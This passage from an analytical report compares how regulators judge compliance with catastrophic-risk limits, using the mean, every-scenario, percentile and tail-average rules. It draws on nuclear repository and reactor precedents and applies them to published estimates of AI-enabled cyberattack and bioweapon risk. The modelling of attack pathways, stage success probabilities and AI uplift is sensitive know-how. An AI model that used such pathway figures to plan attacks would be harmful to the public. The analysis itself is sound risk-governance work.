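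EPA's checks caught mistakes in the department's 2004 application. The department had reused some sets of input values, so its three batches were not properly separate samples. It had also run the calculation for gas-driven releases with 50 sets of values per batch instead of 100, which may have narrowed the range. EPA made it repeat the work, and the mean release at a probability of 0.001 rose from 0.507 to 0.601 units, while the mean at 0.1 fell slightly.

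These calculations did not cover the one serious release so far. EPA's *Criteria for the Certification and Recertification of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2017) recounts that a truck caught fire underground on February 5, 2014, and that nine days later a radiation alarm went off near a newly filled part of the repository. The contamination stopped the department from burying waste for nearly three years. The 10,000-year limits apply only after disposal, so an accident during operation could not violate them, and EPA recertified the site in July 2017. Other rules cover the operating period. A limit that covered only the public's use of an AI system would leave a similar gap, because it would not apply to training or to use by the developer's own staff.

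### Yucca Mountain and the return of the median

The median came up again over Yucca Mountain, Nevada, a decade after EPA had rejected it in New Mexico. The site was to hold spent fuel from power reactors, and Congress had told EPA to write a separate standard for it, consistent with the advice of the National Academy of Sciences. EPA's 2001 standard limited the yearly radiation dose to a person living nearby to 15 millirem for 10,000 years, and judged compliance by the mean projected dose. In 2004 a federal appeals court struck down the 10,000-year cut-off because the Academy had found no scientific basis for it.

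EPA's 2005 proposal extended the standard to a million years, set a looser limit of 350 millirem for the period after the first 10,000, and used the median to measure compliance. The agency argued that over such a long time a few extreme simulations could pull the mean far from most of the results. In 1995, however, it had regarded the median's insensitivity to extreme curves as its main defect. The final rule of 2008 lowered the limit for the later period to 100 millirem and used the arithmetic mean, which the Academy had recommended in 1995, for the whole million years.

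In its licence application of the same year, the Department of Energy estimated that the highest mean dose over the million years would be about 2 millirem and the highest median about 1 millirem. Both figures were well below both limits. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses such repositories and power reactors, never issued the licence, because the government abandoned the project.

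The Yucca Mountain limit also differs in kind from New Mexico's. For each set of assumptions, the analysts average the dose over chance events, such as earthquakes and volcanic eruptions. They then take the mean of those averages across the sets and compare this expected dose for each year with 100 millirem. A rare event with an enormous dose counts only through its contribution to the average, whereas the New Mexico rule sets a separate, stricter probability limit for releases ten times as large.

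### Mean values for operating reactors

For power reactors, the NRC made the same choice in its 1986 safety goals, which use mean estimates to compare accident risks with numerical objectives. The commission added that using means did not remove the need to understand the uncertainties behind them. Its Regulatory Guide 1.174, first issued in 1998, applies this approach to everyday decisions. When a plant's owner wants to change its licence, for example to alter how long a safety pump may be out of service, the guide provides thresholds for judging the resulting increase in risk.

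The main measure is core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that severely damage the reactor's core. The NRC treats an increase of less than one in a million per year as very small. It will consider an increase between one in a million and one in 100,000 if the plant's total is below one in 10,000, and it will not normally accept a larger increase. These limits apply to the mean of the probability distribution that reflects uncertainty in the inputs and any model uncertainty the analysis represents explicitly.

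Much model uncertainty is never given a probability, so a mean cannot include it. The guide handles it separately by requiring owners to identify the assumptions that matter most, recalculate the risk with reasonable alternatives, and explain why a result above a threshold should not count against the change. This is a mild form of the every-scenario rule, since an unfavourable scenario requires an explanation but does not automatically fail the plant. The thresholds are not strict limits either. The NRC examines a proposal more closely as it approaches one, and the owner must also show that several independent layers of protection remain.

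### A limit for each event sequence

Designers of new kinds of reactor can follow guidance that appears to judge scenarios one at a time. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, published it in 2019 as NEI 18-04, and the NRC endorsed it the next year in Regulatory Guide 1.233. The designer lists event sequences, each starting with a fault, such as a pipe break, and ending with a safe shutdown or a release of radiation. The designer then groups similar sequences into families and plots each family on a chart of frequency against dose at the site boundary. Each point has to lie below a line called the frequency-consequence target.

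| Expected frequency of the event sequence | Target dose at the site boundary |
|---|---|
| Once in 100 years | 1 rem |
| Once in 10,000 years | 25 rem |
| Once in 2 million years | 750 rem |

An event sequence is a pathway, and a plant has many of them at once, whereas only one scenario can be true. NEI 18-04 tests every pathway but not every scenario. It handles doubt about the assumptions by classifying each family of event sequences by its mean frequency. It then uses the 5th and 95th percentiles to check how much margin there is and whether the family belongs in more than one frequency class.

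Testing pathways separately would let a designer divide a sequence with twice the allowed frequency into three narrower ones that each comply. Grouping similar sequences into families limits this, and NEI 18-04 also adds cumulative tests. Across all sequences together, doses above 100 millirem at the site boundary must not occur more than once a year. The average risk of prompt death for someone living within a mile must stay below 5 in 10 million per year, and the risk of fatal cancer within ten miles below 2 in a million per year. In October 2024, the NRC proposed new rules for advanced reactors, 10 CFR Part 53, that keep an overall test but let applicants propose the risk measure, subject to NRC approval.

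| Rule | How it treats different assumptions | How it treats different pathways |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico repository, total releases | Mean curve, with 95 percent confidence | Combines them in every curve |
| Yucca Mountain, final rule | Mean dose | Combines them |
| Regulatory Guide 1.174 | Mean frequency, plus tests of key assumptions | Combines them |
| NEI 18-04 | Mean, with percentiles to judge the margin | Tests each one, then all together |

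For the same limit, testing each pathway is less strict than the mean rule, while testing each scenario is stricter. As an example with invented figures, suppose a regulator allows a probability of 0.001 per year for an AI-caused event with at least 1,000 deaths, and there are two threat pathways.

| Probability per year of at least 1,000 deaths | Bioterrorism | Cyberattack | Both pathways |
|---|---|---|---|
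| Safeguards work (weight 0.9) | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 0.0007 |
| Safeguards fail (weight 0.1) | 0.0050 | 0.0015 | 0.0065 |
| Mean | 0.00068 | 0.00060 | 0.00128 |

Each pathway's mean is below the limit of 0.001, so the system passes a test that judges each pathway separately. It fails the mean rule because the two means add up to 0.00128. It also fails the every-scenario rule, because the risk is 6.5 times the limit if the safeguards fail. A company that promised to keep "every scenario" below 0.001 could be making the weakest of these commitments if "scenario" meant a pathway, or the strongest if it meant a case such as the safeguards failing.

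EPA's own wording can cause the same confusion. Its 1995 proposal used "scenarios" to mean sequences of events, such as drilling into the repository, and said that the department could ignore any with less than a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening over 10,000 years. This test applied to each sequence separately, before any curves were drawn. Ten omitted sequences just below the cut-off could together account for almost the whole 1-in-1,000 allowance for the largest releases, and none of the 300 curves would include them.

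## Which rule is better supported?

The mean rule is better supported whenever the scenarios' weights are reliable. Most of the serious disagreement is about what a regulator should do when the weights are unreliable, as they often will be for advanced AI.

### Why a decision-maker needs the mean

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. The decision-maker gives each possible outcome a value, called its utility, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total. When the probabilities depend on which scenario is true, an option's total is

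w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

where Uᵢ is its expected utility if scenario i is correct. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2015), in *Risk Analysis and Decision Theory*, show that Kaplan and Garrick's families of curves fit this theory exactly. Each Uᵢ is itself a sum over outcomes, so the order of the two sums does not matter, and the total depends only on the average probability of each outcome. Two families with the same mean curve therefore have the same expected utility, even if one spreads far more widely than the other.

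The weights also let an unlikely but terrible scenario count in proportion. In the three-scenario example, they included the failed safeguards, which the percentile rule left out.

The mean also takes less work to estimate. Paté-Cornell (1996), in *Uncertainties in risk analysis*, sets out the levels of uncertainty analysis that Touzet and colleagues later applied to AI, and asks when the full version, a family of curves, is worth the effort. A single averaged curve is enough for a verdict under the mean rule, but a regulator needs the family to see which scenarios drive that verdict. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a 1997 review of guidance for earthquake studies, reports that best estimates often come close to the mean of many models. Using a best estimate in place of the mean is dangerous for catastrophes, however. In the three-scenario example, the mean at 1,000 deaths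 is 55 times the figure for working safeguards, which most analysts would have chosen as their best estimate.

The same review cites a result that today's mean should decide the matter only if it will stay roughly constant over the life of the project. Suppose a test next year will reveal whether the safeguards have failed. The mean at 1,000 deaths, now 0.00055, will then jump to 0.05 with probability 0.01 or drop to about 0.00005 with probability 0.99. These average out to today's figure, but the consequences do not balance. If the mean drops, the developer has more room below the limit, but if it jumps, the developer has to withdraw a system that people already depend on. Evidence about AI changes quickly, so a system that barely meets the limit today could easily exceed it within a year. This is a reason to keep a margin below the limit, even if every weight is right.

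### Three objections to the mean

**The weights may be indefensible.** Zanetti (2023), in *Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, argues this for natural hazards, where records cover a few centuries and checking a model would take thousands of years of data. One defence of precise weights is that they describe the experts' own uncertainty, which can be precise even when the data are poor. Zanetti answers that someone who struggles to give a precise probability for an event will struggle just as much to give a precise weight for a model of it. Another defence is that precise weights can stand in for vaguer judgements, but experts often give only verbal assessments, and the numbers an analyst picks to match them can push the mean up or down. Zanetti would replace weights with nested ranges of probability and use a wider range when more is at stake.

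A regulator rarely needs an exact weight, though. In the three-scenario example, the system passes the mean rule at 1,000 deaths if the weight of failed safeguards is below about 0.019, and at a million deaths if it is below about 0.0019. Experts who cannot choose between 0.005 and 0.015 still agree that the system passes at 1,000 deaths and fails at a million. The objection is serious when the defensible weights lie on both sides of the break-even point. That will be common for AI, because nobody has a long record of how safeguards perform against determined attackers.

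A combined mean can conceal disagreement among experts. Suppose three experts put the weight of failed safeguards at 0.001, 0.009 and 0.02. Their average is 0.01, so the combined mean at 1,000 deaths is still 0.00055. But their separate means are about 0.0001, 0.0005 and 0.00105, and the third is above the limit of 0.001. The National Academies suggested showing decision-makers each expert's mean curve for this reason. Unlike percentile curves, mean curves do not change when an analyst reclassifies uncertainty of knowledge as chance variation. The panel warned that the experts' curves are an imperfect guide to how the mean will move, since new evidence may prove all the present experts wrong.

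Navaie (2026) points out in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that an AI system can perform very well on average and still have rare, severe failures. Navaie adds that nuclear regulators "do not judge safety by expected outcomes" and instead require redundancy, layered protection and explicit uncertainty analysis.

The precedents contradict this claim as written. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, which Navaie cites, compares the mean frequency of core damage with numerical thresholds. The final Yucca Mountain rule limits a dose averaged over both chance events and assumptions, which is an expected outcome. In *Critical views on the application of some methods for evaluating accident probabilities*, Beninson and Lindell, of the Argentine and Swedish nuclear and radiation agencies, describe the expected consequence as a common measure of a source's potential impact. Navaie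 is right that regulators do not rely on such figures alone, since Regulatory Guide 1.174 also requires several independent layers of protection. The complaint about averages applies to test scores and expected harm, but not to the mean exceedance curve, which still shows the tail.

### The case for judging every scenario

Daniel Ellsberg described the classic evidence that people treat unknown odds differently from known ones. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 in an unknown mix. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No set of weights on the possible mixes can justify both preferences. Preferring the first urn for red implies that red has less than an even chance in the second, and preferring it for black implies the same of black, but the two chances must add up to 1.

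Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler turned this aversion into a formal rule in 1989. The decision-maker starts with a set of probability distributions that might be right, finds each option's lowest expected utility across the set, and picks the option for which that minimum is highest. If, for each scenario, the set includes a distribution that gives that scenario probability 1, each option is scored by its worst scenario, as under the every-scenario rule.

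Borgonovo and colleagues connect this rule to the mean with one parameter, λ, that measures aversion to uncertainty of knowledge. For a single kind of disaster with probability pᵢ in scenario i, their formula amounts to replacing the mean with

(1/λ) × ln(w₁ exp(λp₁) + … + wₙ exp(λpₙ))

As λ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary mean. As λ increases, it approaches the worst scenario's probability. In the three-scenario example, the figure for 1,000 deaths is 0.00055 at λ = 0, reaches the limit of 0.001 when λ is about 24, and then rises towards 0.05. Setting λ to 24 has the same effect as raising the weight of failed safeguards from 0.01 to 0.019, so it is less extreme than it sounds. A regulator who suspects that the experts have set this weight too low by a factor of two would already refuse the system.

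Supporters say such caution is rational when harm is severe. Borgonovo and colleagues quote a 1992 paper by Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck, which argues that rationality should allow people to pay extra to replace uncertainty due to lack of knowledge with chance variation, and gives severe reactor damage as an example. Irreversible harm strengthens the case, because a regulator can reverse a refusal but not a catastrophe. A defender of the mean can accept all of this and respond with a lower limit, because irreversibility makes a bad outcome worse, or with a delay, because it makes waiting for evidence more valuable. Neither effect is a reason to treat a one-in-a-billion scenario like a one-in-ten scenario, which makes sense only if nobody can tell which is which.

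Ellsberg's finding is weak support for a regulatory rule. Fox and Tversky (2000) report in *Ambiguity Aversion and Comparative Ignorance* that people prefer to bet on their own vague beliefs in areas where they feel competent. If so, developers who feel they know their system well would not share outsiders' aversion to ambiguity, even though the odds are equally uncertain.

The main practical objection to requiring every scenario to meet the limit is that one pessimistic scenario could rule out any general-purpose AI system, since someone can always describe circumstances in which the system helps to kill a million people. The usual reply is to count only credible scenarios. This brings weights back in, because calling a scenario credible means judging that it is not too improbable. But judging whether a scenario's probability is above or below one in a thousand is much easier than giving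 it a precise weight, so the reply has some force.

The rule also distorts the choice between safety measures. Suppose one measure cuts the weight on the scenario where safeguards fail from 0.01 to 0.001, and another cuts the risk in that scenario from 0.05 to 0.045. The first lowers the mean by about 0.00045 and the second by 0.00005, but only the second improves the worst case. Paté-Cornell (2002), in *Risk and Uncertainty Analysis in Government Safety Decisions*, examines how different degrees of conservatism affect such rankings across government programmes.

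Refusal has uncertain consequences too. In Borgonovo and colleagues' nuclear licensing example, the alternative to a licence has a known benefit. But if a regulator blocks an AI system, users may move to a rival's system with weaker safeguards, and a consistent worst-case analysis would have to include that. In *Ambiguity, Reasoned Determination, and Climate-Change Policy*, Chambers and Melkonyan (2016) compare the worst-case rule with another that also drops part of standard expected utility theory. They find that the two can give opposite recommendations even when everyone agrees about attitudes to risk, the value of the future and the degree of uncertainty.

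### The incentive to leave scenarios out

Under the every-scenario rule, an extra scenario can never help a developer and may make the application fail. A thorough analyst who lists a thousand possibilities is more likely to fail than a careless one who lists ten. Under the mean rule, a remote scenario adds almost nothing to the estimate, so the developer can include it and let the regulator see it. A scenario with a weight of one in a million and a 0.05 yearly probability of at least 1,000 deaths adds 0.00000005 to the mean, a 20,000th of the limit in the example.

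Under the mean rule, developers can still benefit from leaving out the scenarios that matter most. Dropping the failed-safeguards scenario and spreading its weight over the other two cuts the mean at 1,000 deaths tenfold. A developer can also lower the mean by reducing a bad scenario's weight or adding harmless scenarios. Reviewers can see a weight in the application and challenge it if it looks too low, but to challenge an omission they first have to think of the missing scenario themselves.

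The EU AI Act already creates this kind of incentive, because a provider can declare that a system in a listed high-risk area poses no significant risk. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, use "risk hacking" to describe the danger that providers will choose whichever reading of "probability" suits them. A provider might treat any harm that has not appeared in its data as having zero probability, which rewards collecting less data. It might also report the probability of harm per interaction rather than per year, which can make a large risk look small. If the chance of harm is one in a billion per interaction, the chance of at least one harm over a billion independent interactions is 63 percent.

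Regulators leave scenarios out as well. In a 2002 case about a proposed store for spent reactor fuel, the NRC declined to discuss terrorist attacks in its environmental review because it could not quantify the risk. The mean rule is vulnerable to the same reasoning, because a scenario cannot enter an average without a weight. It can still go on a list of scenarios that must each comply, so the every-scenario rule is safer against this kind of omission, as long as the regulator writes the list.

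### Are limit lines themselves incoherent?

Both rules compare curves with a limit line. Evans and Verlander (1997) argued in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that such limits can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent decisions, and that a regulator should instead minimise expected disutility, which is average harm.

The unreasonable results arise because the verdict depends only on the point where the curve is highest relative to the line. Høj's *F-N Criterion lines* considers a line that allows a probability of 0.01 per year for one death or more, 0.001 for ten or more, and so on. A system whose only possible accident kills ten people, with a probability of 0.001 per year, just complies, and its expected harm is 0.01 deaths per year. A system whose curve touches the line at every whole number of deaths up to 1,000 also just complies, but its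 expected harm is 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000), or about 0.075 deaths per year, which is 7.5 times as high.

Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, use two systems to restate the proof of inconsistency. Each system is allowed at most 1/n accidents per year that kill at least n people.

| | Accidents per year with at least 10 deaths | Accidents per year with at least 100 deaths |
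|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| System 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Limit for each system | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Both systems together | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Combined limit | 0.2 | 0.02 |

Each system is exactly at its limit, so the pair should be at the combined limit, but it reaches at most 55 percent of that limit. The pair would still comply if both systems caused accidents 1.5 times as often, although each would then break its own limit. A company could get two unacceptable systems approved by presenting them as one.

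The same weakness affects the mean rule. The limit from the first section is 0.02 per year for at least 10 deaths and 0.002 for at least 100. Suppose there are two equally likely scenarios. In one, the system has a 0.03 chance per year of an accident that kills 10 people. In the other, it has a 0.003 chance per year of one that kills 100. The first scenario breaks the limit at 10 deaths and the second breaks it at 100. But the mean is 0.0165 at 10 deaths and 0.0015 at 100, so the system passes. The regulator would approve it while knowing that either scenario, if true, would require refusal. The every-scenario rule avoids this result, and so does a limit on expected harm, because expected harm is 0.3 deaths per year in both scenarios.

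Defenders of limit lines answer that a line sets the most risk a regulator will tolerate and is only one part of the decision. The consultancy Risktec describes a common framework in which a risk above the upper limit is unacceptable except in extraordinary circumstances. Below that limit, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth, or until the risk is low enough to be broadly acceptable. Both of Høj's systems would meet the upper limit, but the second system's operator would probably have to do more to reduce its risk. Borgonovo and colleagues describe a similar procedure, in which thresholds are used to rule out unacceptable options and a different criterion is used to choose among the rest. Regulators can also address the merging of systems by deciding in advance what counts as one system. For AI, they would have to decide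 whether a limit applies to each model, each release or the whole company.

Bedford (2013), in *Decision Making for Group Risk Reduction*, finds that the expected disutility formulas in use since the 1970s give extra weight to disasters but do not respond to uncertainty about how often accidents happen. Bedford proposes formulas that do respond to it, with separate settings for aversion to disasters and aversion to risk. A regulator who dropped the limit line would still have to decide how much to distrust the weights.

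The slope of the line also involves a value judgement. If harms ten times as large must be a hundred times as rare, as under the New Mexico repository's limits, each death in a 1,000-death accident counts as much as a thousand deaths in separate accidents. Høj calculates that, at 7 million Swiss francs per death, such an accident would count as a loss of 7 trillion francs. A steeper line, with a thousandfold drop in probability for each tenfold rise in harm, gives 7,000 trillion francs, far more than the world produces in a year. Høj recommends estimating the indirect damage of large accidents explicitly, instead of building it into the slope.

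### Rules between the two

Percentile rules are the most familiar compromise. Zanetti notes that earthquake engineers who do not use the mean usually take the 85th or 90th percentile. According to Gasiola and colleagues, a regulator who uses a high percentile deliberately overestimates the risk out of caution, while one who uses a low percentile underestimates it to avoid unnecessary requirements. They recommend neither, and suggest requiring estimates under several interpretations. The choice of percentile matters a great deal in the three-scenario example, where the 95th percentile at 1,000 deaths is 50 times the 5th.

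Percentiles are also easy to misread because they depend on the analysts' assumptions, as *Conditional Uncertainty Analysis and Implications for Decision Making* (Paté-Cornell, 1999) shows using the New Mexico repository. If those assumptions were cautious, the true percentiles are lower than the published ones. By the same logic, a safety case that assumed only unskilled attackers would report a 95th percentile that is too low.

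Any version of the mean rule should include a confidence bound on the mean, as EPA requires in New Mexico. The bound accounts for sampling error but not for wrong weights, so it does not settle the argument about them.

A regulator could also both require the mean to comply and cap the risk within any credible scenario, for instance at ten times the limit. The cap affects only scenarios with a weight below one in ten, because a heavier one that exceeded it would break the mean rule on its own. In the three-scenario example, the cap would rule out the system at 1,000 deaths, where the mean rule alone would allow it. The weakness is that a developer could avoid the cap by splitting scenarios until none counts as credible. If the cut-off is a weight of 0.001, a scenario of weight 0.002 can be split into three variants that each fall below it. To prevent this, the regulator would have to define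 the scenarios or group similar ones together.

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a related safeguard for AI systems, which has not yet been tested. For each potentially severe consequence, the developer describes at least one severe but plausible scenario and estimates the resulting loss, without assigning a probability. Until this is done, the claim that the organisation could withstand the loss remains unresolved, even if the average is favourable.

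Averaging over the worst few percent of scenarios accounts for errors in the weights more directly. Finance uses a similar measure, expected shortfall, which averages the worst losses. Here the regulator ranks the scenarios by risk at each level of harm, takes the worst 5 percent by weight, and requires their average risk to be below the limit. This average equals the highest mean possible from raising some weights up to 20-fold and lowering others to compensate. The share the regulator chooses therefore reflects how wrong it thinks the weights might be.

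| Share of scenarios averaged | Largest allowed increase in any weight | At least 1,000 deaths (limit 0.001) | At least 1 million deaths (limit 0.00001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (the mean rule) | none | 0.00055 | 0.00005 |
| Worst 50 percent | 2-fold | 0.0011 | 0.0001 |
| Worst 10 percent | 10-fold | 0.0055 | 0.0005 |
| Worst 5 percent | 20-fold | 0.0104 | 0.001 |
| Worst 1 percent | 100-fold | 0.05 | 0.005 |

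The last row equals the every-scenario result because the failed safeguards make up exactly the worst 1 percent. Unlike a percentile, the average rises whenever the risk rises in any of the worst scenarios, and a remote scenario can rule out a system only if its risk is high enough to offset its low weight. But a developer can still lower the average by omitting a bad scenario. The regulator also has to justify the share, though this is easier to debate than a percentile, because people can compare the weights experts gave in the past with what happened and see whether they were typically wrong by a factor of two or of twenty.

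## What AI risk estimates exist that a limit could be applied to?

The AI probabilities in the worked examples so far are invented. Researchers have published real estimates since late 2025, but most give either an expected loss or the chance of a broadly defined catastrophe. Applying either the mean rule or the every-scenario rule requires a family of exceedance curves for a particular AI system, and none of the published estimates provides one.

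Experts also do not agree on how to produce an estimate. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, reports no consensus on what the state of the art is. It compares two proposals. One estimates harm along selected threat pathways, and the other uses networks of conditional probabilities to set thresholds. The pathway approach comes from SaferAI, a research organisation where several of the paper's authors also work, and has already produced numerical estimates.

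### From benchmark scores to annual losses

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) models the risk along each pathway as the product of how often attackers try, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much harm a successful attempt causes.

1. Analysts choose the pathways by combining types of attacker, target and attack. For cyberattacks this gives 560 combinations, so they keep a small set, favouring attacks that are plausible, common in the past or likely to benefit from AI.
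2. They split each pathway into quantities that an expert can estimate, such as the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success at each stage, and the damage per success.
3. They estimate each quantity for a world without AI assistance, using incident reports and other statistics.
4. They choose an indicator of what an AI system can do. At present this is a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks.
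5. Experts estimate how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. A computer combines the estimates in a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from the experts' ranges.

The fifth step depends most on judgement. An expert might look at a coding task and estimate how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware if that task were the hardest its AI system could reliably solve. The expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts then discuss and revise their answers.

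SaferAI ran a small test of the third step. The team altered three of the twelve probabilities in a ransomware pathway, and the reasons given for them, then sent the pathway to a cybersecurity expert for review. The expert objected to all three, but the team had warned that some values might be false, and two of the objections were mild. When the team raised the chance that attackers manage to run their code from 50 to 85 percent, the expert called it "probably a little high" and suggested 60. A reviewer who can spot an error of that size might still miss a tenfold error in a probability of one in 100,000, and whether a system meets a limit on catastrophes depends on probabilities that small.

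In the sixth step, each run of the simulation multiplies one drawn value for each quantity:

expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Each run is one complete set of assumptions, so it counts as a scenario, but it yields a single figure for expected annual damage rather than an exceedance curve. The spread across runs reflects only incomplete knowledge. Murray and colleagues could therefore say they are 90 percent confident that expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion, but not how likely damage is to exceed $1 billion in a given year.

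Kaplan and Garrick's objection to expected harm applies here too. An expected loss of $100 million a year could mean 100 attacks costing $1 million each, or a 1 percent chance of a single attack costing $10 billion.

An expected loss does set a ceiling on the exceedance curve. If the expected loss is M, the chance of losing at least x cannot exceed M ÷ x, because otherwise those losses alone would raise the average above M. The $10 billion attack reaches this ceiling. But the ceiling is too high to help with a strict limit. To use it to show that the chance of losing at least $1 billion is below one in a million per year, a developer would need an expected loss below $1,000 a year.

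To produce real curves, the computer would have to simulate many years within each scenario, drawing a random number of successful attacks and a random loss for each attack. Murray and colleagues list this two-level simulation as a possible extension and say they left it out to keep the first version simple. It would also need new input, because their experts estimate the average damage of an attack and their uncertainty about it, but not how much damage varies between attacks. The team acknowledges that leaving out this variation probably understates the total risk when the distribution has a fat tail, meaning that rare, enormous losses make up much of the average, and it recommends modelling tail risks separately.

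### Nine cyberattack pathways

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine pathways, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They divided each attack into stages taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics, and assumed that an attack succeeds only if every included stage does. They also assumed that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system and that defenders do not respond to the new threat.

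Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine pathways, ransomware attacks on small businesses. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each was asked for 50 sets of estimates per round, covering ten quantities at five levels of AI capability. For the other eight pathways, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to generate estimates in the roles of five invented experts. One human expert then checked these estimates for implausible values.

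Human and simulated experts both estimated the ransomware pathway, so their estimates can be compared. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of the number of attackers, number of attempts and damage were up to 70 percent lower. Because these gaps multiply, the human experts' estimate of how much AI raises the total risk was more than ten times the simulated experts' in some comparisons. If the same bias affects the other eight pathways, their totals are too low, and there are no human estimates to check them against.

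In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected loss above the level without AI. It fell in the other two, which cover state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. This was partly because the simulated experts expected clumsy AI tools to get in the attackers' way, and partly a side effect of how they expressed uncertainty. The estimates without AI had wide ranges with a long upper tail, while the simulated experts gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges. Without the long upper tail, the average was lower, so the risk appeared to fall.

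The human experts' results have the opposite shape. Their mean for the ransomware pathway is higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated values. The tails of their estimates also grew heavier as they considered more capable AI. A regulator who used the median would see much less risk than one who used the mean.

Murray and colleagues published charts of these distributions for all nine pathways. The charts show uncertainty about the average annual loss, and they note that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds a given amount. They also advise against using the numbers directly for decisions.

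Splitting an attack into stages and multiplying separate estimates leaves out links between the factors. An expert who judges the whole attack can allow for more criminals trying it once it becomes profitable, or for defenders spending more once losses mount. The method's designers acknowledge that it omits the link between profitability and the number of attackers. If success and the number of attackers rise together, both the average loss and the chance of a very bad year are higher than estimated.

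### A dollar figure for one model

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the same product to estimate how much one AI system would add to the world's cyber losses. The expected harm from each pathway is N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm per success. The harm that AI adds is summed over all pathways and multiplied by an exposure factor, which is 1 if anyone can use the model through a public interface, 2 if anyone can download it, and much less if only vetted customers have access.

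The calculation starts from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues divided this among ten pathways, choosing values for N, P and h so that the pathways add up to the total. To estimate the effect of AI on attacks against large companies, they used a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. In that test, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts. They ruled out Cybench, one of the two benchmarks in the SaferAI study, because the best models now solve about 93 percent of it.

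With public access, the model adds $67.9 billion a year in losses. About 73 percent of that comes from phishing, fraud and other high-volume crime by less skilled attackers. Disruption of critical infrastructure and the compromise of national systems cause the largest losses per attack, but together they add about $10 million a year.

Anterola and colleagues do not draw an exceedance curve, but their values for each pathway are enough to calculate a rough one.

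| Loss from a single attack | Extra attacks per year with at least this loss |
|---|---|
| $4 million | 4,500 |
| $50 million | 1.6 |
| $500 million | 0.35 |
| $3 billion | 0.0026 |
| $10 billion | 0.00024 |

The total of $67.9 billion is 68 times the authors' $1 billion yardstick, but the table implies only about one extra attack costing $1 billion or more every 380 years. The yardstick comes from a Californian law about single incidents, and the authors caution that an annual total is a different quantity. A system could therefore far exceed a limit on expected harm because of many small crimes and still meet a fairly strict limit on catastrophes.

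The lower rows of the table are not very reliable, though. The estimates use a single cost for every successful attack on a given pathway, which caps the cost of a ransomware attack on a large company at $4 million. If one in a million of the 4,500 extra attacks on large companies cost $1 billion, the frequency of such losses would nearly triple. The same values also imply that, without any help from AI, about seven attacks a year cost at least $3 billion each, which is easy to miss in the $500 billion total.

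The $67.9 billion figure comes from a single calibration and has no distribution around it. The outside estimate of cybercrime has a 90 percent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and across that interval the result ranges from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion. The probability of a successful attack on a large company is also uncertain. Multiplying the stage-by-stage probabilities from the SaferAI study gives 0.084, about a seventh of the 0.6 from the simulated network, but using the lower figure would reduce the total only to about $52 billion. The calculation also assumes that AI does not help defenders. If AI prevented three-quarters of the added high-volume crime, the total would be $30.7 billion.

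A regulator could treat these alternatives as scenarios and apply either rule to them, but nobody has given most of them weights. With a $1 billion limit, the choice of rule would matter for vetted access but not for public access, where the estimated harm is above the limit in all of these cases. To get below $1 billion, exposure has to fall to about 1.5 percent of its public level. The authors assume that vetting reduces exposure further, which lowers the harm to $0.32 billion, but they describe their exposure factors as priors without a source.

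### Why biology has no number

Anterola and colleagues tried the same approach on biological attacks and stopped before reaching a figure. In cybercrime, each factor can be checked against records, but there have been effectively no sophisticated modern biological attacks. No one has observed the full chain of steps succeeding, and the casualties are hypothetical, so the probabilities experts can supply for each stage can't be tested against past attacks.

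Evidence about AI systems does not fill the gap. On a test of practical virology knowledge, the best models score about 52 percent and experts about 22 percent, but the test covers only one stage of an attack. Anthropic's trials come closer to covering every stage. On a protocol-writing task, people with help from Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it, and the ratio for Opus 4.5 was 1.97. Opus 4.5's successor was judged slightly less helpful. The trials were small and reported without confidence intervals, so the differences may be noise. Anterola and colleagues conclude that no existing test is at once hard enough for current models, validated by outsiders and broad enough to cover every stage of an attack.

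They describe the rule they would adopt if the evidence existed. Experts would estimate how much AI helps at each stage, and a simulation would combine the estimates. The threshold would be crossed if, at the 90th percentile of the simulated scenarios, AI multiplied the chance of success by more than a set factor, such as two. The increase would have to come at the stages that now stop most attackers, which are acquiring, preparing and delivering the material. This percentile rule applies to a ratio, so an increase from one in a billion to two in a billion would count the same as an increase from 1 to 2 percent. A regulator would therefore still need to know the number of attempts and the harm to tell whether a limit on catastrophes had been met.

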